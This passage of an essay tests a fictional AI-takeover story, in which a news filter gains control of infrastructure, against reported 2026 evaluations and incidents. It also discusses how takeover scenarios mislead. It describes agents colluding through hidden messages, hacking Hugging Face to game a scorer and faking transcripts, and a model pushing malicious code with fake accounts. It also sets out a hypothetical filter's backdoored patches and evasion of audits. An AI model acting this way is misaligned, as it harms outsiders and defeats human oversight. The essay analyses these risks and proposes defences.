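Outside evaluators have begun to look inside these companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot study of the risks from AI agents used internally at Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta, which owns Facebook. An evaluator looking for out-of-control agents inside Meta would have little reason to check which candidate the news feed favoured. Companies also limit what evaluators can publish, as METR found in its later study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, though METR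 had the right to tell readers that redactions had been made and whether its conclusions depended on them.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks that people are talking about auditing AI companies before the science is ready. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to undermine human control, and when a model does well on an alignment test, it can be hard to tell whether training has just taught it to pass such tests. So an auditor with full access to Facebook might still not know what result would prove the filter safe.

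### Do the warnings get through?

In the story, AI safety researchers grow increasingly alarmed, but their warnings never make the headlines. That prediction looks poor in 2026. In September, Moody described months of talk about AI agents going "rogue", a word Moody considers clickbait. Cotra reported that a number of researchers and industry leaders now think the danger of losing control of AI is urgent enough to justify slowing its development soon. OpenAI and Anthropic had both said they were slowing some of their training to improve safety.

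But those warnings did not have to get past a filter. Many outlets were competing for the story, and the incidents involved real victims and actions that anyone could understand. The coverage is good evidence that a press with many competing outlets will report on dangerous AI. It is weaker evidence about what would happen in a country where most people get their news through one system, and it doesn't show that anyone would have noticed a problem with no victims and no false statements.

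If the filter started to suppress its critics, they would have trouble convincing people of it, because complaints about hidden suppression are common on every platform. Many conservatives believed that Twitter was restricting their reach when Jack Dorsey ran it, and Musk's opponents now make the same accusation against X. A safety researcher who had lost half their readers because of the filter would sound much like other users disappointed with their numbers. The researcher's best hope would be to publish somewhere the filter didn't control, which again depends on whether the competitors survive.

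The filter would also have less to suppress because many people would not read a warning anyway. In the Reuters Institute's survey, 42% of people said they sometimes or often avoid the news, and a quarter were casual users, who typically see it about once a week and have little interest in it. The filter would still need to hide the warning from the journalists, officials and keen readers who might act on it, but these are the people most likely to have other sources.

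## From the news feed to critical infrastructure

Even a news filter that has decided an election can't open a valve in a waterworks. Its influence depends on other people's decisions, and any of those people may decide differently. The candidate it helped elect may change course, lose in court or leave office after four years. Software with permission to change a power station's code can alter how the station runs without persuading anyone.

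In "A plausible story about AI risk", Fasecure gives the filter that permission. Someone leaks zero-day flaws, attackers use them, and only Fasecure's customers escape. Murpt makes the product compulsory for government agencies, and frightened companies buy it too. The filter's goal is still to limit fake news, and anything that makes it harder to unplug helps it do that.

The leaks also provide an innocent explanation for how Fasecure learns of new flaws. The product openly watches the internet for reports of them, so it could have found each one on the obscure site where it was posted. The filter has to hold back its own repair until after the post. Otherwise, people would ask why Facebook had found the flaw and not warned the software's maker.

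The plan requires the filter to find flaws that nobody else has fixed, leak them without leaving evidence, repair huge numbers of systems quickly, and win enough trust that the systems' owners allow the repairs.

### Finding flaws

In 2022, finding flaws was probably the most far-fetched of these abilities. By the end of 2026 it had the most evidence behind it.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It considered the model's hacking ability too dangerous for general release, so it gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing to secure their own software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and distinguished discovery, which is finding a weakness in a program, from exploit development, which is working out how to take advantage of it. On an index of about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploit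 development, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

The evidence on discovery was harder to interpret. At 21 notable organisations, recorded serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so the organisations may have found more flaws partly because they searched much harder. In curl, an already heavily audited code library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that the new model's advantage was more in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious.

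The filter mainly needs to be good at finding security flaws, because others carry out the attacks in Hutchins's scenario. If the anonymous posts only describe each flaw, a model from before Mythos might have been good enough to write them. The attackers would need the rarer skill of exploiting the flaws, although by 2026 they could get help from an AI of their own.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* tested a later OpenAI model on finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. The success rate on easy challenges rose from 14% with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% with Astra. It rose from 15% to 30% on medium challenges and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, Elite. Sol did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones, so the labels are only a rough guide to how difficult a challenge is for a model.

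Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can take over entire simulated company networks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the network called "The Last Ones", succeeding in three of ten attempts. That network was small and weakly defended, and its designers had planted a route for attackers. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a much harder network, with stronger security and no planted route. Both Astra models solved it in every completed run, without human help, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

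AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. Nobody was defending the network, whereas a real electricity company would have staff watching for intruders. Still, the network fell only eight months after a model first beat the weak one. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. One way to reach that level is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected, real-world critical systems without human intervention. The filter in the story needs roughly this ability, which is no longer hard to imagine.

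### What OpenAI's agents wanted from Hugging Face

A model that can break into a network may have no reason to do so. The July 2026 incidents provide some evidence about such reasons, because in each one AI agents attacked real organisations that nobody had told them to attack.

OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a secret string as proof. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of the tasks are impossible. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that agents stuck on impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and discovered they could leave one another messages in a system for distributing software packages. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages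 and files.

Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the secret strings, which would have been enough to pass. But they believed that the automated scorer would also read their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, and broke in. They mainly hoped to learn how the scorer worked. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never set up the transcript check.

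The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. Most joined anyway, because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating and were generally inclined to help their peers. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% took part. At least one refused. To gain information for the others, some agents also ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chances.

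This willingness to cooperate is relevant to the story, which assumes that the copies of the model behind Face News and Fasecure will act as one. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of a single research model. Within days, they developed a division of labour, with coordinators and recruiters, and a system of signed messages to prevent impersonation. None of this was in their instructions. One researcher thought OpenAI's training in collaboration might explain it, but the investigation did not test this.

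The agents' goals were much smaller than the filter's. They were trying to get a passing score, and nothing in their reasoning suggests a plan to keep control of Hugging Face. Most of them stopped running early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not determine. When Hugging Face shut out the rest a day later, some decided to wait until the service recovered. The investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or their later intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure.

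#### Could anyone trace the leak?

In the story, nobody can identify who posted the flaws. The Hugging Face investigation shows how that anonymity might fail. With access to the agents' transcripts, Wijk and colleagues could trace virtually any message on the board to the agent that wrote it, and Facebook would presumably have similar records for the filter. But someone investigating a pipeline attack would start with the obscure website and the Russian hackers, and would have no obvious reason to ask Facebook for its model's logs. As long as nobody suspected the filter, the leak could go untraced even if those logs recorded it.

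The agents also developed a way to make a transcript show one command when they had run another, and about 7% of the transcripts contained such fakes. All the fakes the investigators found were small, obvious tests. As far as anyone could tell, the agents never managed to erase anything from the record afterwards. They were trying to fool the scorer, and none of the reasoning the investigators saw was about fooling people, but a false record would mislead a human reader just as well.

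There was too much material for people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Its reviews often reflected the point of view of the agent under review. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit harmful code under an innocent description, and the review did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. Wijk and colleagues found no sign that the model had lied deliberately, but they were not confident that they would have noticed. This supports the worry about letting the filter's own model review its records.

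### Malicious code and invented supporters

An incident at AISI the same month is closer to the Fasecure step, because the model tried to get its code into other people's software. AISI had asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the usual safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations.

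According to AISI (2026), in the most serious case Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI says that no real-world harm resulted. Security specialists call this a supply-chain attack, because it reaches its victims through software they already rely on. Fasecure would do the same on a far larger scale. It would not need fake accounts to vouch for it, because it would have stopped twenty attacks and its real customers would have good reason to trust it.

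The model was again trying to finish its task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulations to find out why the model had gone so far. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers warn that a model that gives invalid reasons for its actions could be harder to monitor.

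Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in other companies' models. They recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model reasons that it is in a simulation. In a separate evaluation, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

None of these models showed a long-term plan for control. They harmed outsiders, or tried to, in order to finish a short task. The filter's job never ends, so a motive no worse than theirs might lead it to go much further and deceive a great many people. This is a guess, and testing it would require giving a model an open-ended task and a long time to work on it, which these experiments didn't do.

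### Who checks the patches?

Project Glasswing is the nearest real counterpart to Fasecure. Anthropic had built a model that could be used to attack a great deal of software, and it offered the same model to defenders. Palo Alto Networks, one of the participants, said that in under three weeks frontier models did the equivalent of a year's penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into a system with its owner's permission. Unlike in the scenario, Anthropic announced the danger openly, and the participants used the model to look for flaws. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that the results depended on people who could direct the models and check what they found.

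Those people are also a bottleneck. Finding flaws faster doesn't make anyone safer until somebody repairs them, and Epoch AI expected that if such models became widely available, defenders would have to patch much faster to prevent a large rise in successful attacks. An office can install an update overnight, but a power station may run for months between planned shutdowns, and its engineers test changes first because a bad update can stop the plant as effectively as an attack. In the story, Fasecure repairs systems while they are running, so its customers have to give up most of that testing. They accept this because a second AI tool confirms that each patch is safe.

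Hutchins says this tool uses abstract interpretation, a real technique for working out what a program could do without running it. Suppose a program looks up the item at position x + 5 in a list with positions 0 to 19. If the tool can prove that x is always between 0 and 10, the position is always between 5 and 15, so the program can never read past the end of the list, whatever its input. If the tool can prove only that x is between 0 and 20, it can't rule out position 25, so it raises an alarm even if x never exceeds 3 in practice.

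The tool in the story is also "AI-powered", and how far its verdicts can be trusted depends on what the AI does. If the AI suggests a range for x and ordinary software then confirms the range, a bad suggestion wastes time but can't produce a false verdict. If the AI decides which alarms to ignore, the verdict is only as trustworthy as the AI. It would be worse still if the tool used the same model as the filter, since it might share the filter's blind spots or aims.

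#### Proofs that a computer can check

Machine-checked proof applies the same division of labour much more strictly. An AI can write the proof, but a small, separate program checks every step by fixed rules. If a dishonest AI submitted a false proof, the checker would reject it, so the customer doesn't need to trust the AI.

Such proofs used to take too much work for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took experts 20 person-years. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced work that used AI to write such proofs for open-source software libraries. By then Facebook could have offered its customers a proof that a patch was safe, which is far better than an AI's opinion.

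A proof establishes only the property that somebody chose to prove. For example, a proof might show that a program can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, as long as the program does only one thing at a time. That proof doesn't cover longer inputs or the same program doing several things at once. It also doesn't rule out a backdoor. A login program could accept both the right password and a second one that only the filter has, and it would still pass because accepting the second password doesn't cause a memory error.

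A careful customer could also ask for a proof that the repaired program behaves exactly like the old one except on inputs that triggered the flaw. The second password would then fail, because the old program rejected it. But somebody has to define which inputs trigger the flaw, and if the filter writes that definition, it could include its password. The customer must also check that the program it runs is the one in the proof, and that the compiler and the chip behave as the proof assumes.

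Even a perfect proof about one patch would not stop Fasecure from changing the same system later. The filter's control comes from its standing permission to make changes, which it could use without exploiting any flaw. To limit that control, the customer would have to require a proof for each new patch and keep the checker out of Fasecure's reach. The customer would also have to refuse any patch that failed the check, even during an attack, which would probably be the hardest condition to keep.

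### Would governments install it?

Fasecure might spread even without Murpt's executive orders. In the commenter's version without Murpt, it spreads on its merits, and events in 2026 suggest that agencies will adopt a powerful security model without being ordered to.

The US National Security Agency and other agencies kept using Anthropic's Mythos model although the Pentagon had designated it a supply-chain risk, according to the OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026), an AI-generated summary on the organisation's incident monitor. Unauthorised users had meanwhile gained access to the restricted model through a contractor. In Britain, *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), published by the science ministry (DSIT) and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes government work on applying frontier AI to cyber defence across the public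 sector.

In these examples, governments use models for security work, but none shows that a government has permitted a model to rewrite the software of essential services unsupervised. In the commenter's slower version, a government could grant that permission gradually. An agency might first let the product suggest repairs, then install minor ones, and then install urgent ones at night when nobody is available to approve them. The product's record would make each extension easy to defend.

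Nuclear launch sites are the least believable item on Hutchins's list. Launch systems have traditionally used isolated equipment and required more than one officer to act together, and the governments that own them have good reason to adopt new software slowly.

#### Other companies can find flaws too

Rival suppliers are a bigger obstacle than cautious officials, because Facebook would have no monopoly on AI security tools in 2026. NIST, the US standards agency, reported that four publicly released models with private weights had completed "The Last Ones", and that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had done so once in ten attempts. AISI found that two recent models with freely downloadable weights performed about as well on cyber tasks as private models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. AISI cautioned that this finding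 did not predict whether open models would match the more recent jumps by private ones.

Competitors would shrink the filter's supply of secrets. Suppose it knows of 100 flaws that nobody else has found, and that other people's tools find and repair 5% of the remaining ones each month. After a year it would have about 54 left, or about 7 if the monthly rate were 20%. The filter could keep looking for new flaws, but each secret would be worth less, and it would have less time to choose the best moment for a leak.

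Other companies' products could also inspect Fasecure's patches, and some customers would choose those products instead. A filter that controlled a third of the power grid could cause severe blackouts, but it could not stop people from switching it off, because the remaining systems would still obey their owners. The takeover in the story therefore depends on Fasecure having almost the whole market, which Hutchins arranges by having every unprotected company suffer. If several good products were on sale, the filter would have to leak flaws that only the competitors had missed. Honest comparisons would then favour Fasecure, but investigators might wonder why attackers kept finding exactly those flaws.

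Yet the same spread of capable models gives the filter an easier route. Uren (2026) writes in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, appear to have given up on keeping powerful hacking tools away from malicious users. If attackers have such tools anyway, a security product will sell without any secret help. After AISI's December result, the National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience, Constantin reported. The filter could skip the anonymous leaks, which are the riskiest part of its plan and the only part that is plainly a crime, and wait for customers.

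The evidence from 2026 suggests that Fasecure would be easier to sell but harder to turn into a monopoly. A single supplier could still win if governments wanted one standard product, or if several brands ran on the same underlying model. Buyers can guard against both by using suppliers with different models and making sure they can remove any one supplier's product without shutting down.

### While people run the power stations

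At the end of the story, the filter has killed nobody, and Hutchins says it won't as long as people work in the factories that supply its hardware and power. The filter still depends on human workers despite its new control over infrastructure. It can reduce a power station's output, but it can't replace a broken turbine blade, repair a power line after a storm or mine the copper for a new one.

The incidents of 2026 did not change that, because the agents acted only through computers. Even a sudden advance in robotics would not be enough by itself. Robots would have to run the mines, refineries, chip factories and power grid, and also build and repair other robots. If they could do 99% of the jobs, the filter would still need people to do the rest, but those people would not have to be free or well informed. If the filter's objective counted only the false stories people read, workers who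 never saw any news would meet it.

If machines took over all that work, people would lose both this protection and their economic importance. The change would probably be visible for years, since a mine is harder to build in secret than software. But the filter might not have to cause it, because companies would automate their factories to save money, and Face News could report each new factory accurately and with enthusiasm.

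Hutchins's reassurance also assumes that the filter would try to keep itself running, but running serves its objective only by keeping fake news down. A world without people would have no fake news even with the filter switched off, so the filter would no longer need factories or power stations. It would need them only until it had finished killing people, and to deal with any survivors who might start spreading fake news again.

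So human labour protects people as long as killing them would be slow or uncertain, because if the filter lost electricity partway through, it could not stop the survivors from gossiping. If its goals also included its own survival, it would have to wait until robots could replace human workers. If its only goal was to keep the count low, it could act as soon as it was confident of succeeding quickly, even while people still ran every power station.

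## What concrete stories add to the argument, and how they mislead

Hutchins could have posted the seven claims behind "A plausible story about AI risk" as a list. The plot makes them easier to picture and remember, but it adds no evidence for them. A reader who finishes the story more worried has reason to check whether the worry comes from the claims or from the plot.

People write such stories to show that an outcome is possible, to forecast it, to find the weak points in an argument or plan, and to persuade. A detail that helps with one of these purposes can hinder another. The anonymous leaks of zero-day flaws help show how a news filter could get into a power station, but they would make a forecast less likely to be right, because the filter could get in some other way.

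### Showing that something could happen

Hutchins was mainly trying to show that a takeover is possible without exotic technology. One coherent route is enough to show that, even if it is unlikely. But every step has to be feasible, and fiction makes it easy to pass over a step that isn't. The story gives the filter's decision to seek power a single sentence, and a reader who has seen many films about rebellious computers may not notice that anything is missing.

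In "AGI Ruin", Yudkowsky makes a stronger claim for his nanotechnology scenario, calling it a lower bound on what a sufficiently powerful intelligence could do. If people can already think of one way to kill everyone, a far more capable system could do at least that well, and would probably find something better. Similarly, a chess beginner who spots a winning line for a grandmaster opponent can expect to lose, even though the grandmaster may well win another way.

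Yudkowsky's nanotechnology story sets a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do only if the nanotechnology would work. He thinks detailed physical analysis supports this. Critics used to ask him how anyone could know that even a superintelligence could work out how proteins fold. He hears this less often since AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind system that predicts protein shapes. AlphaFold 2 answers that objection, but it doesn't show that proteins mixed in a beaker could assemble themselves into a working factory.

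Hutchins's plot can serve as a second lower bound, with more ordinary steps. Yudkowsky's scenario has few steps, but one requires strong assumptions about physics and chemistry. Hutchins's needs little speculative physics, but it has many steps, and most depend on decisions by voters, companies and officials. Readers who distrust speculative engineering will probably prefer Hutchins's version, though those who distrust long chains of human decisions may not.

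### Stories as drafts and stress tests

Christiano treats his takeover stories as drafts. He introduced *Another (outer) alignment failure story* as the latest in a series that he and others had gradually improved, and said he wanted to keep questioning the parts that didn't make sense. He expected the story to change even if his basic views about alignment stayed the same.

He also suggested variations on the story. In one, the AI systems care only about the data going into their own hardware, so each could seize its own machines without corrupting every sensor in the world. In another, they have some unrelated goal and behave well only until they have enough power, which would usually make the failure happen earlier. He was also a bit sceptical that society would be as competent and unified as the one he described. In a messier version, AI systems would commit fraud and steal much earlier,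 while people yelled at one another and the processes for fixing such problems broke down.

Christiano guessed that his story was at about the 10th to 20th percentile on three scales: how hard alignment is, how competently society handles AI, and how badly things turn out. The three are not independent, since harder alignment makes a bad outcome more likely, but if they were, the chance of a world at least that extreme on all of them would be between 0.1% and 0.8%. Even a careful author can write a story that is worth studying but very unlikely to come true as written.

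The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, uses stories to test policies. In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, the group asks anyone with a policy proposal to write a plausible story in which the proposal makes the world better. In one of the group's own drafts, the United States and China agreed to pause AI development at an early stage. The writers then realised that a robust agreement would need ways for each side to check on the other, and that much of the technology for this didn't exist. They added a crash programme to develop it, and the problem changed their view of which policies were most urgent.

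The group also recommends asking whether the world in a story is "in equilibrium", meaning that every actor has already done whatever best serves its interests, given what the others are doing. Hutchins's world does badly on this test because the filter's rivals resist so little. A commenter on the group's post objected that governments often act from ego or whim. That is a fair warning against assuming everyone is rational, but it would be odd if all of the rivals failed to defend themselves.

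AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a long scenario of this kind published in July 2026, describes an international deal that delays superintelligence until 2040 and presents it as a recommendation rather than a prediction. The plan was detailed enough for critics to raise specific objections. Tom Davidson objected that it would leave the world with a lot of extra computing power, which companies could quickly redirect to AI research if the rules broke down. Larsen (2026), in *Plan A*, responded by suggesting a version that mainly limits computing power instead. He also called for a large set of competing scenarios, because a plan that nobody has ever worked through in detail is more likely to contain hidden difficulties or contradictions.

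Hutchins's story works well as a stress test, perhaps better than Hutchins intended. For example, a water company that refuses to give any supplier standing permission to rewrite its software is safer from the filter, from a careless supplier, and from a hacker who has broken into a supplier. So the company should refuse even if the story is very unlikely.

### "AI 2027", a story meant as a forecast

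Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) said their goal in writing the scenario *AI 2027* was "predictive accuracy". It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems speed up AI research until they produce superintelligence. The team wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped that draft and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the parts of governments and companies, and on comments from more than 100 readers. They later added a second, more hopeful ending.

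Many people took the title to mean that the team expected superhuman AI by 2027. In November 2025 the team added a note to explain that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their median estimates were somewhat later. Suppose a forecaster gives 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028 and 12% to 2029, and spreads the other 53% thinly over later years. Then 2027 is the most likely year, but the forecaster still gives a 53% chance that the event will happen after 2029. A story needs a date, and the most likely year is a natural choice.

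Forecasters at FutureSearch who read the scenario early found it far-fetched. They expected research bottlenecks, commercial incentives and government intervention to make progress slower than it predicted. A year later, one of them wrote that many of its specific predictions seemed "scarily close" to reality. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most qualitative predictions were on schedule. OpenAI's annualised revenue had reached about $20 billion, against a prediction of $18 billion. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, the best score by mid-2025 was 74.5%, against a prediction of 85%.

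An outside scorecard from April 2026, *AI 2027 tracker*, counted 27 of 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track. Four were behind, and the other 22 were still emerging or not yet testable. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, from the same month, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved their forecasts earlier. Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028 for AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers.

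The scenario's most important prediction about 2026 was that AI would speed up AI research, making software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of the year. This was behind schedule in the February grading, but it looks much better after METR's October estimate for Anthropic. That estimate was also 1.9, but the match is a coincidence, because METR was measuring how fast models were improving, and AI assistance explained only part of the increase.

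So far, events have mostly tested the early part of the scenario. The tracker's writer noticed that many people dismissed the outcomes rather than the timelines. Correct predictions about revenue should do little to change those people's minds, because a forecaster can be right about how quickly AI improves and still be wrong about whether it will turn on its makers.

In his previous scenario, written in 2021, Kokotajlo correctly predicted that models would reason in written steps, that the United States would restrict exports of AI chips, and that training runs would cost $100 million. But he has acknowledged that AI propaganda, the part of the scenario closest to Hutchins's story, has been less effective than he feared.

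Planners can write several scenarios instead of relying on one. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from Britain's Government Office for Science, combines six major uncertainties in different ways to produce five scenarios. It leaves out any action by the British government so that officials can test policies against each one. The scenarios can overlap, and the real future will probably contain parts of several. Brookings' *Rise of the futurists* (2020) gives a reason to prefer a set like this: people who plan around a single scenario are more likely to fix on their first estimate of a risk and fail to revise it.

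### Why detail convinces

The main objection to concrete stories is that adding detail makes them more convincing but less probable. Two events can't happen together more often than either happens. People who judge the combination more likely than one of its parts commit the conjunction fallacy.

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, found that people readily make the mistake of judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. In their best-known problem, participants read about Linda, an outspoken 31-year-old who studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. The great majority thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller. When told only that Linda was a 31-year-old woman, almost all participants avoided the mistake.

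In 1982 they also asked 245 students to estimate the chances of various events in the following year. Some students gave an average probability of 2.2% to a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. Others gave an average of 3.1% to a California earthquake that caused such a flood. The earthquake version had to be less likely because it was more specific, but it gave the flood a cause.

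Experts made the same mistake at a forecasting conference in Istanbul, where most of the 115 participants were professional analysts. One group put the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983 at 0.14%. Another group put the probability of a Russian invasion of Poland together with a suspension of relations at 0.47%, more than three times as high. Neither group saw the other's question. Readers of a takeover story also see the detailed version without the bare outcome to compare it with.

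Motives are especially persuasive. In another problem, participants thought it more likely that a suspect had killed an employee "to prevent him from talking to the police" than that he had killed an employee. Tversky and Kahneman found that a motive tends to have this effect when it explains the act well, seems fairly likely in itself, and would not have occurred to people immediately. The ending of Hutchins's story fits this description. "The filter kills everyone" sounds absurd, but adding "so that nobody can read fake news" makes it sound explained. The version with the motive must be less likely, because the filter could also kill everyone for other reasons.

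In *Conjunction Fallacy*, Yudkowsky himself used the Poland experiment to warn LessWrong's readers about futurists. He asked them to consider how many details their favourite futurist adds to each amazing prediction.

#### Imagining an event, and listing the ways it could happen

Just picturing an event can make it seem more likely. Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the 1976 presidential election. Afterwards they were more likely to predict that the candidate they had imagined would win. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (2012), in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, describe a similar experiment in which people who imagined being arrested came to think it more possible. In another, homeowners who had imagined enjoying cable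 television were more likely to subscribe later.

As that work's title suggests, the effect can also reverse when an event is hard to imagine. This may partly explain why Hutchins's story works on readers who were unmoved by nanotechnology. Hardly anyone can picture a molecular factory, but almost everyone has used a news feed. But that familiarity could make the filter easier to imagine without making it any more likely.

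Listing the ways an event could happen has a similar effect. According to Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994), people judge an event more probable when its description lists specific possibilities, and less probable when the alternatives are listed in the same way. In *Auditor Probability Judgments*, experienced staff at large accounting firms more than doubled their estimate when the researchers split one hypothesis into four that together meant the same thing. Later experiments found that listing unusual examples can instead lower an estimate.

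Someone who reads five takeover stories may therefore become more worried without having learned anything new. A sensible precaution is to write out failed takeovers in as much detail as successful ones. For example, the filter might be myopic, a campaign's data analyst might notice the pattern, an engineer might find the leaks in the logs, or a power company might insist on testing every patch. Perhaps not many people would share these stories, though.

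Tversky and Kahneman also found a way to make this mistake less common. They asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Although the second group is part of the first, 65% of students gave it a higher figure. Only 25% did so when asked how many of 100 men were in each group, and 11% when they also estimated how many of the men were over 55.

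### Seven steps

The same remedy works for Hutchins's story. Imagine 1,000 worlds in which Facebook installs a powerful fake-news filter, and suppose each of the seven claims has a 70% chance of being true if all the earlier ones are. The filter learns to influence its readers in 700 worlds. In 490 of those it also seeks power, and in 343 of those it can change people's opinions with true stories. It reaches most people in 240, nobody proves it is biased in 168, and it gains control of infrastructure in 118. In 82, it also has a reason to remove humans and acts on that reason once it no longer needs workers.

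A reader could find every step likely and still give the whole story only about an 8% chance. The result depends heavily on the figure for each step:

| Chance of each step, given the earlier ones | Chance of all seven |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% |
| 70% | 8% |
| 80% | 21% |
| 90% | 48% |
| 95% | 70% |

One weak step can make a story as unlikely as seven middling ones can. If six steps are each 95% likely and the seventh is 10% likely, the whole story is about 7% likely. Looking for the weakest step is therefore more useful than arguing about the average.

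Shorter versions of the story are more likely. The first six claims are enough for a takeover without any killing, and if each step has a 70% chance, there is a 12% chance that all six are true. Biasing an election requires only the claims about true stories and wide reach. If each has a 70% chance and they are independent, there is a 49% chance that a single company could tilt an election, regardless of its software's goals.

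This kind of multiplication can also give an answer that is much too low. People often forget that each figure has to be the chance of a step given that the earlier steps have already happened. Suppose advanced AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control, and each of seven steps has a 95% chance if it is hard and a 45% chance if it is easy. A reader who doesn't know which is true would give any single step a 70% chance, and seven of those multiply to 8%. The correct answer is the average of 0.95⁷ and 0.45⁷, about 35%. Once six steps have happened, AI is almost certainly hard to control, so the seventh has a chance of about 94%, not 70%.

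Yudkowsky calls a version of this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. A sceptic can make nearly anything look improbable by dividing it into enough steps, giving each a modest probability and ignoring other ways to reach the same result.

### Many routes to the same place

Ignoring the other routes to takeover is the larger problem. Tversky and Kahneman warned that scenarios make people judge an outcome that follows from a chain of likely steps as more probable than an equally probable one that can come about in many unlikely ways. So someone who judges AI risk by a single story may overestimate the chance of that story and underestimate the general danger.

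Suppose there are 20 different takeover stories, each with a 2% chance of coming true. If they are independent, the chance that at least one comes true is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. Showing that one is impossible lowers this only to about 32%.

But stories often share assumptions. Suppose all 20 depend on training tending to produce AI systems that seek power, and there is a 10% chance that it does. If it does, each story has a 20% chance of coming true. Each still has a 2% chance overall, but the chance that at least one comes true is now just under 10%. Another 20 stories with the same assumption would add almost nothing to that chance, while evidence against the assumption would make all of them less likely.

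The stories people tell fall between these two cases. The filter, Friendlyface and the influence-seeking systems in Christiano's *What failure looks like* all require AI that pursues power. The first part of Christiano's essay doesn't, and neither does the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe. In Tegmark's version, the humans want the power. All of these stories depend on AI becoming very capable and people coming to rely on it, which looks more likely in 2026 than it did in 2022. They also depend on nobody correcting the problem in time, which remains in doubt.

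### Fiction and refuted details

Some critics think that belief in AI catastrophe comes from fiction. A takeover makes a good story because it has enormous stakes, heroes and villains, and a machine with almost magical powers. Many people found LessWrong through Yudkowsky's fan novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, has dismissed many such scenarios as science fiction.

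A belief's origin doesn't settle whether it is true. Submarines appeared in novels before any navy depended on them. The objection is stronger as a point about selection. People repeat exciting stories and forget dull ones, so the dangers everyone has heard of may be the most dramatic rather than the most likely. The objection also applies to any step that readers accept only because they know it from films. In Hutchins's story, that step is most likely the filter's pursuit of power, which needs support from theory and experiments because the plot provides none.

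Fiction can also make people too dismissive. Someone who associates AI risk with *The Terminator* may assume that a warning about news feeds and software updates is equally silly.

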